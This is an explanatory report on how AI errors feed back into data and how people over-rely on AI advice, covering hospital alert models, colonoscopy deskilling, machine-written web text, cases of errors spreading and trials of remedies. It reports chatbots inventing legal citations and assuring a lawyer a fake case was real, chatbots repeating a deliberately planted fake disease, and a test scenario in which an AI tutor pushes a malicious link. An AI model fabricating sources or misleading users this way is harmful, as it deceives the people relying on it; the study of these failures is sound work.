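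A hospital's records show when a system raised an alarm and what staff did next, so researchers can look for signs that the system alters the data it reads. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a model that warns of problems such as respiratory failure. Laboratory testing frequency was 74% in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but patients who set off an alarm are probably sicker than average, and staff might have tested them anyway.

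BEACON's risk scores depend partly on recent tests as a sign that staff are worried, so they could fall sharply when test results were out of date, even if patients were not recovering. In one analysis, the fall was from 0.18 to 0.01. Staff who find a low score reassuring might order fewer tests, which would lower the next score further. An earlier evaluation on stored data had found only a minor effect of this kind, but the effect was much larger in use.

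The closest thing to a direct test of retraining a model on data it has influenced comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, a model called CHARTwatch has alerted staff there to patients at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. As described earlier, patients whom an alert saves look like false alarms in the records. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, estimated how much this would harm the model's performance if the hospital retrained it.

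One study surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next.

The researchers then simulated retraining rather than observing a retrained model on the wards. They assumed that an alert would save 10%, 30% or 50% of the flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated, and judged 10% closest to what they had seen. They estimated that each retraining lowered CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

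A small loss is plausible at that rate. If the model flags 70% of the patients who would deteriorate, as in this simulation, and alerts save 10% of those flagged, only 7% of the bad outcomes disappear from the records. If alerts save half of them, 35% disappear, so more useful alerts do more damage to the data.

The 10% is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient without the alert. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unexpected deaths on the general medicine ward fell by 26% after the hospital introduced the tool. If the alerts caused the whole fall and the model flagged 70% of the patients who would otherwise have died, the alerts saved about 37% of those flagged patients. Retraining would then do more harm than the poster's main estimate suggests. However, other changes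 in care may explain part of the fall, and the model also predicts transfers to intensive care, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

Colacci and colleagues also tried retraining after removing every flagged patient who had not deteriorated, and concluded that this may help. But this also removes genuine false alarms, so every flagged patient left in the data did deteriorate. A model trained on this data could overestimate risk without any fall in its AUC.

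Other clinical models have become less accurate after deployment, but that alone is poor evidence of a feedback loop. In *Validation is not enough*, one system's AUC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after its first six months in use. Successful treatment could cause such a drop even if the model is as good as before. For example, if a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 20 of them, the records will show 80 apparent false alarms instead of 60. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* models how this distortion depends on how often alerts lead to treatment and how well the treatment works.

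Patients and hospital practices also change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of predictions about which children would need a hospital bed. The simulation used past records, which the model could not have influenced, yet its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Hospitals have good reason to retrain, but Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, note that reports of retraining after deployment are rare for approved AI medical devices. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell how often hospitals retrain a model on data it has influenced.

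### Doctors working without the AI again

Human checks are less useful if people become worse at doing the work alone. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

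Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients in the earlier procedures and eight in the later ones. These are too few cases to show that detection of the most dangerous growths was unaffected.

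The patients before and after may have differed. Zhou points out that it is unclear from the study whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI, and Sánchez adds that season or a longer-term trend could have contributed to the result. However, the share of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%. This should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result more striking.

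Workload is another possible cause. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a further 734 procedures with AI after it was introduced, bringing the total for those three months to 1,382. If the counts reflect how busy the doctors were, their workload rose by 74%, and hurried doctors may miss more. The study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, so readers cannot check this explanation.

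Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they had grown used to a system that pointed things out. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when the AI was on. Inattention may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, although patients would be no better off in the meantime.

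A Norwegian trial followed the same 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The table compares detection without AI in the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found growths less often afterwards.

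| Doctors | Before AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues concluded that doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. But for the experienced doctors, the interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among these doctors, but does not rule out a smaller, still substantial one.

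The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not detect a decline confined to the smallest polyps. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and two years of practice might have hidden some decline. The Polish centres were still using AI for other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A temporary lapse in attention could therefore have appeared in the Polish study and faded in the Norwegian one.

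Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). Among 4,712 patients, they found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved further. Because the study covered only one hospital, general improvements in training or equipment could have concealed a loss of skill.

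*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a different concern, that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The researchers had matched the two groups of patients, but matching can only balance the characteristics they recorded. Invasive cancers are often large and hard to overlook, so a twofold difference might mean that more patients with cancer happened to be examined without AI.

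Doctors generally find more adenomas during colonoscopies when they use AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports this for an American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies, which compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received the AI with 97 that did not. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether part of that gap could arise because doctors who had grown used to AI performed worse without it. To answer this, researchers would need to know which doctors in the comparison groups had already used such a system.

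Even if AI raises detection overall, a loss of skill among doctors would leave more of its errors uncorrected. Suppose the AI marks 80% of growths and a doctor independently notices 70%, so that together they miss 6%. If the doctor's detection rate fell by a fifth, as the Polish rate did, the doctor and the same AI would together miss about 9%. Every missed growth would also enter the records as healthy tissue. In the model of the labelling loop, the loss of skill corresponds to a rise in *h*, the error rate of people working alone, and each extra point of *h* adds a point to the final error. Hiding the AI's output from some reviewers would also produce worse labels than it did before the loss of skill.

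### Checking at the office

People who use chatbots at work may also have less practice at checking. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks for which they had used generative AI (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). Workers with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. They also said their work had shifted from gathering information and writing towards checking and adapting the AI's output.

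The survey cannot show that confidence makes people careless, because an easy task may lead someone both to trust the AI and, sensibly, to think less hard about its answer. The researchers did not check the finished work for errors, so they could not tell whether less thinking led to more mistakes. People may also be poor judges of their own thinking, especially if they have stopped noticing when they skip a check. In an experiment described earlier, people's reports of their own reliance matched their behaviour only loosely.

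### How much new text comes from machines

Errors that people leave in a chatbot's text can reach later models through the web. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles. The share of new articles classified as mainly AI-written reached about half by late 2024, then levelled off. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), by the search-marketing software company Ahrefs, reported that 74% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025 contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written.

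The figures differ so much partly because a page with one machine-written paragraph counts towards the 74% but not the 2.5%. Both companies also relied on detectors, which make mistakes. When Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT, the detector wrongly classified about 4% as AI-written. False alarms at that rate cannot explain a share of one half. The detector may also have missed machine-written text that people had edited.

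*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) used changes in how often certain words appeared to estimate the share of text that language models had written or substantially altered, without classifying individual documents. By late 2024, the estimated share was about 18% in consumer complaints about financial services and up to 24% in corporate press releases.

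None of these figures measures the share of AI-written text in a model's training data, because developers filter what they collect and may discard most of the low-quality articles that fill marketing sites. AI-written text is not necessarily wrong, but any errors that follow a pattern could persist through retraining.

There is less evidence about paid annotation, and some of it is out of date. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. They studied only 44 workers, on a task that is easy to hand to a chatbot. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) that about a third of participants from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research, said they had used a language model to help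 answer open-ended questions.

Both results concern written answers. A worker who only chooses between "genuine" and "fake" leaves no writing style to analyse, so a label copied from a chatbot looks the same as the worker's own. A developer who pays for new human labels to correct a model may therefore unknowingly receive labels that contain another model's errors.

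## Documented cases of errors that circulated

Some researchers, journalists and Wikipedia editors have traced how particular mistakes spread, which can't be learned from estimates of how much text is machine-generated. Tracing works best when a mistake is so odd that two people would be unlikely to make it independently. Even then, they can usually document some of the steps and have to infer the rest.

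### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph very small things. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, yet on 15 April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used the phrase. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

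| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digitisation joins words from two columns | The scanned pages | Documented |
| Iranian papers use the phrase in 2017 and 2019 | The papers themselves | Documented, but the translation error is inferred |
| Language models reproduce the phrase | Tests on several models | Documented |
| The models learned it from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages | A comparison of what is known about different models' training data | Inferred |
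| Authors took it from a model | The phrase became more common in the 2020s | Inferred |
| Newer models learned it from those authors' papers | None beyond the order of events | Inferred |

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had picked up the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers and checking whether they continued with the phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

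The pattern fits the Common Crawl explanation, because GPT-3's training data included that archive and the two older models' data did not. But GPT-3 was also over 100 times as large as GPT-2, so it could memorise more of its training data. The test also prompted the models with text from the papers in question, and a model that can complete a memorised passage may never produce the phrase when a chemist asks for help with a methods section.

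The evidence is weakest for the claim that authors got the phrase from AI models. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist commented on the phrase in November 2022, after noticing it in a paper published that year. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the last day of that month. The paper's authors could have used an earlier model, but people could also have spread the phrase without one. Most of the papers found in an early search had authors from Iran, who could have made the translation error independently. The paper the chemist noticed also matched a Farsi advertisement selling authorship, and sellers of ready-made papers often reuse text. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that a model picked up the phrase from the scan and a network of fraudulent authors then copied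 the model's text.

Whatever its source, the phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper on cellulose made by bacteria, the publisher replied that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures". Elsevier eventually corrected the paper. By then, Springer Nature had retracted the chemist's paper, citing several problems, and the publisher MDPI had changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in a third paper.

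Removing the phrase from training data is harder than correcting a paper. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter would also remove articles that explain the mistake, from which a model could learn that the phrase is nonsense.

### Wikipedia in languages with few editors

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and some have hardly anyone to correct bad pages. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates are based on the volunteers' impressions rather than a systematic count.

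The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had the same problem. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how people who did not speak the language filled much of the edition using translation tools, which produced grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who did not know the language. This is an extreme case of over-reliance, because the contributors could not check what they published.

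Bad pages can then harm models that learn from them. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied filters designed for messy web text to every non-English edition of Wikipedia. The filters removed a large share of the text, including pages in the wrong language, repeated templates and many articles written by bots. Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as models trained on everything, or better, so in most cases the removed text had been useless or harmful. The gains were largest for the lower-quality editions. However, the paper tested general language models rather than translation systems, and a page written by a bot is not necessarily a bad translation.

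It is documented that translation tools have put errors on Wikipedia pages and that training on poor pages makes models worse. The loop would be complete if a translation system learned errors from these pages and repeated them to the next contributor. That is plausible, especially since languages with little written text are more exposed to model collapse, but it is an inference. In the Greenlandic case, the early nonsense came from experimental translators, and Google Translate added the language only in June 2024. Stronger evidence would be a meaningless word that appears first on the old pages and later in the output of a newer system trained on them.

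Wikipedia's Language Committee has since accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Its reasons, given in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, include a lack of editors and the risk that machine-made nonsense would misrepresent the language. Only one or two of the roughly 60,000 Greenlandic speakers had contributed over two decades. Closing the edition keeps out new bad pages, but it cannot remove old ones from datasets that developers have already downloaded.

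In March 2026, the English edition, which has far more editors, banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except for machine translation from other editions. The ban does not apply to the small editions, where a rule would still need people who can recognise a bad translation.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

A chatbot asked for legal precedents may invent a case, complete with a name, court, date and quotation. If a lawyer files these details without looking up the case, they enter the public record under the lawyer's signature. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injury on a flight, lawyers in New York cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and believed it when it said yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine in 2023.

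The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known public database of court cases involving citations invented by AI, which listed several hundred decisions by late 2025. It can include only cases in which a court noticed the problem, so it does not measure how often lawyers file invented citations.

At least one court has relied on citations of this kind. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted. The order relied on two decisions that did not exist. An appeal court cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer, whose appeal brief contained more false citations. The judges suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI but did not establish this.

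*Mata v. Avianca* shows lawyers relying too heavily on AI, and *Shahid v. Esaam* shows that a judge can pass on a false citation by trusting a lawyer's draft. Neither case establishes a loop, which would also require an AI system to pick up a false citation from a filing or an order and give it to someone else.

Invented references have also entered the scientific literature, in much larger numbers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and gave what they call a conservative estimate of 146,932 for 2025. The timing makes language models the likely cause of the rise, but it doesn't establish where any particular reference came from.

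*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, which flagged thousands of references in open-access biomedical papers as suspected fabrications. These references combined plausible but non-existent titles and author names with identifiers that belonged to unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Anyone who followed the identifiers would have reached the wrong paper, so it seems neither the authors nor the reviewers checked them.

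A reference in a published paper looks more trustworthy than one in a chatbot's reply, because readers assume that the author has read the cited work and a reviewer has had a chance to object. A later author might therefore copy a false reference, and a model might learn it from both papers. The audits document false references in published papers, but not whether other authors copied them or models learned them.

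### A disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long at screens. In early 2024, they planted it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed.

The scientists who invented the disease made the hoax easy to spot. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name translates as "lying loser" and that at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* adds that the supposed funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

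By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies came after people asked about bixonimania by name. A search for an invented word finds the planted pages, so it is not very surprising that a chatbot repeated them. Other replies came after people asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which is more worrying because a patient might ask the same thing.

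The link between the planted pages and the chatbots' answers is better documented than anything in the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", because the team had made up the disease and the chatbots' information about it could hardly have come from anywhere else. It is less clear how the chatbots picked it up. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to show how training data shapes a model's answers, but the first blog post dates from mid-March, and developers rarely train and release a new model within a few weeks. A chatbot that searches the web could have found the pages almost at once, so the earliest replies probably came from search. An error can therefore reach a chatbot's users from a web page without any retraining, and it may disappear from the answers just as quickly once the page is gone.

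The disease also reached a peer-reviewed journal. In March 2026, *Cureus* retracted an article by three dermatologists in India about dark skin around the eyes. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision. According to Smithsonian magazine, such citations suggest that scientists had not read the preprints, since anyone who had would have noticed the jokes.

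The reference could have come from a chatbot, but the authors could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search or copied the citation from someone else. The retraction notice does not mention AI. The hoax's spread to chatbots and to the journal is documented, but its spread from a chatbot to the journal's authors is only inferred. There is also no evidence that a chatbot later learned about bixonimania from the *Cureus* article.

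The server that hosted the preprints has since removed them. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after *Nature* reported on the hoax in April 2026, so published corrections can spread the same way errors do.

### Which errors leave a trail

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that an error can spread in a particular way. Chatbots presented the bixonimania hoax as medical fact, and a false citation ended up in a court order in *Shahid v. Esaam*. Neither case shows how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar errors did not spread.

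Errors that people catch early leave little record. Suppose chatbots put 10,000 mistakes into draft documents, readers remove 9,900 before publication, and the other 100 spread. Someone who looks for cases a year later will find only those 100, and could easily conclude that most mistakes spread, when only 1% did.

The collection will also miss many mistakes that did spread. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is easy to find because no careful author would write it, so one search brings up nearly every example. A slightly wrong drug dose or date is hard to search for because it looks like any other number. If 95 of 100 mistakes are of this kind, the collector may find only the other five. Documented cases can therefore make an error seem more likely to spread than it is, and make the total number in circulation seem too small.

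An audit like the one by Zhao and colleagues avoids part of this problem by checking a defined set of papers, but it does not show where each false reference spreads. The bixonimania team could trace how its error spread, but it planted only one. Researchers could estimate how often errors recirculate by planting many harmless ones and counting how many reappear, though this would mean adding falsehoods to sources that other people use.

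## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Errors are hard to find once people have accepted and copied them, so it is better for reviewers to reject them at the start. Researchers have tried changing what a system shows, when it shows it and how it words its advice. Other approaches give reviewers feedback, payment or training. A third group protects the data by discarding suspect labels, collecting labels made without AI assistance and sampling a model's outputs.

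A useful trial reports how people respond to both wrong and correct advice, because a remedy that makes them trust a system less may also make them reject more of its good advice. The reviewer in the thousand-case example accepted 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and rejected 45 of 900 correct ones, for an accuracy of 89.5%. Suppose a remedy reduces the number of wrong recommendations accepted to 40. If the reviewer still rejects only 45 correct ones, accuracy rises to 91.5%. If the reviewer now rejects 135, accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though over-reliance has dropped by the same amount.

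### Explanations

People might notice bad advice more often if they could see the reasons for it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About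 half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them.

The heatmaps contained the information clinicians needed to notice the AI's error. In one example, they highlighted the patient's bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

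Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than their data support. The improvement with the biased model was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps could have undone almost two-thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn what a suspicious heatmap looks like.

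Neurosurgeons gained little from explanations either. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a heatmap-style explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% to 88.5%, but the last increase could easily be due to chance. These averages do not show whether the explanation helped on the scans that the AI got wrong.

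An explanation can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. Each version of each task had about 100 participants.

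Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when shown only the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right but, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights written by one of the researchers did no better than automatic ones, so poor-quality explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

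One remedy was to show evidence against the system's answer as well as evidence for it. If a beer review began with praise and ended in disappointment, the display would highlight both passages. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with one-sided highlights.

### When explanations make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier, but do little when people could easily have solved the problem themselves or when the explanation is as hard to check as the answer.

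In one trial, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The drawn route saves little effort in a small maze, which takes moments to solve, but in a maze of 50 by 50 squares, checking the route for walls is much quicker than finding the way out.

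The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes and made no detectable difference in the smallest, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. Accuracy in the largest mazes also rose, so participants were not simply rejecting more suggestions, whether correct or incorrect. The researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in over-reliance.

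This account helps explain the earlier failures. Highlighted words in a beer review do not rule out a negative final sentence, so a careful reader still has to read the whole review. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray influenced the AI, but not whether that part contains signs of pneumonia. By contrast, the court assistant's quotations let students check its answers directly.

But the researchers designed every wrong route in the maze experiment to contain a visible mistake, which gave explanations an advantage they often lack. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer can have no obvious flaw, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made flaws harder to spot. The maze result supports explanations that let people test an answer, but these may be unavailable when the answer is a medical prognosis or a judgement about someone's character.

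Romeo and Conti similarly concluded from their review of 35 studies that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Other studies found problems with explanations that were too complex or too simple. The review recommends explanations that prompt people to verify the answer themselves.

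### Making people think first

A more forceful approach is to prevent people from accepting advice immediately, using what psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them. Participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

To make a meal lower in carbohydrates, participants looked at a picture of a plate, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The analysis included 199 people, each of whom tried two of the study's designs.

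The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient. The paper gives the figures for wrong suggestions and for all questions. The figures for correct suggestions are approximations calculated from those two.

| | AI's suggestion correct | AI's suggestion wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

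Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with the AI alone, but people without AI still did much better. Forcing therefore removed a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with forcing seem to have made slightly less use of correct suggestions, which were three times as common as incorrect ones. If the rates in the table stayed the same, forcing would improve accuracy when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time and reduce it above that. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that forcing is most useful when the system is mediocre or when accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice. Checking labels for a new model may be an example of the latter, given the risk of a feedback loop.

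Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who said they enjoyed demanding thought, it raised the share of wholly correct decisions after a wrong suggestion from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The figures are low because a wholly correct decision required choosing both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement.

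The original figures give only weak support to the common claim that forcing is unpopular, and to Romeo and Conti's report that participants trusted and preferred the simpler designs. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.91 with simple explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found forcing significantly more complex, but no more mentally demanding. Those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so an organisation that chooses a system by user ratings could end up with more over-reliance.

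Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks too. Romeo and Conti describe a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues in which showing the advice first improved accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. When clinicians answered first, some clung to their answer after the AI disagreed, and others became too trusting after it agreed. Cao and colleagues found that giving people more time to look at a problem before the advice appeared encouraged them to trust their own judgement, while giving them less time to decide afterwards increased the advice's influence.

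### Two answers, or part of the question

A system could also show several possible answers, or ask people only about the parts of a question that are difficult for it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on reading comprehension, science, logic, facts and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. They concentrated on questions for which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had reported the least confidence. Of the 122 questions in the final test, the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 wrongly.

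In the first method, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, *subtask delegation*, the model split a question into about nine smaller ones and answered each. People helped with the roughly one-fifth of these where the model's confidence was low, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one.

| | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
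|---|---|---|
| People without either method | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Two answers helped people significantly only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But a similar pattern could appear even if people checked every suggestion carefully, because only a right suggestion gives them something useful to adopt. Better evidence is that people adopted the model's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference.

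Unlike the suggestions in the carbohydrate experiment, the method did not lower people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong. That may be because a second answer signals doubt, or because the questions were so hard that people would have got few of them right anyway. The comparison group also had access to help, since all participants could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely.

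Delegation did not show the same gap between right and wrong cases, which the researchers take as a sign of lower over-reliance. This could equally mean that the method did not work, because it produced no significant gain in either kind of case. The paper is also inconsistent about what participants saw. According to its analysis, they answered without seeing the model's answers, but according to its description of the display, each smaller question came with the model's proposed answer. If people did see those answers, the experiment cannot show that hiding them protects against over-reliance.

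The results varied greatly with the kind of question. Delegation raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on factual questions that required several separate searches, such as finding a politician who took office in the year of some other event, but it produced no correct answers on the three sets of questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the tutor's supposed subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Human reviewers could not correct this mistake by answering the questions well, because the model had already chosen the questions.

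### Stating uncertainty

A system that flags its uncertain answers could direct people's attention to the cases most worth checking. In the beer-review experiment, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, compared with one of the 25 on which it was most confident. If people accepted its answers on the confident half and judged the other half themselves with their unaided accuracy of 82%, they would be right on about 89% of all the reviews. That equals the accuracy of participants who saw the AI's confidence and exceeds the AI's 84%. The calculation is optimistic, however, because reviews that are hard for the AI are probably harder than average for people too.

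Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so their experiment cannot show how much the stated confidence contributed. In the carbohydrate experiment, one group saw the explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, a confidence figure. Its results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the explanation.

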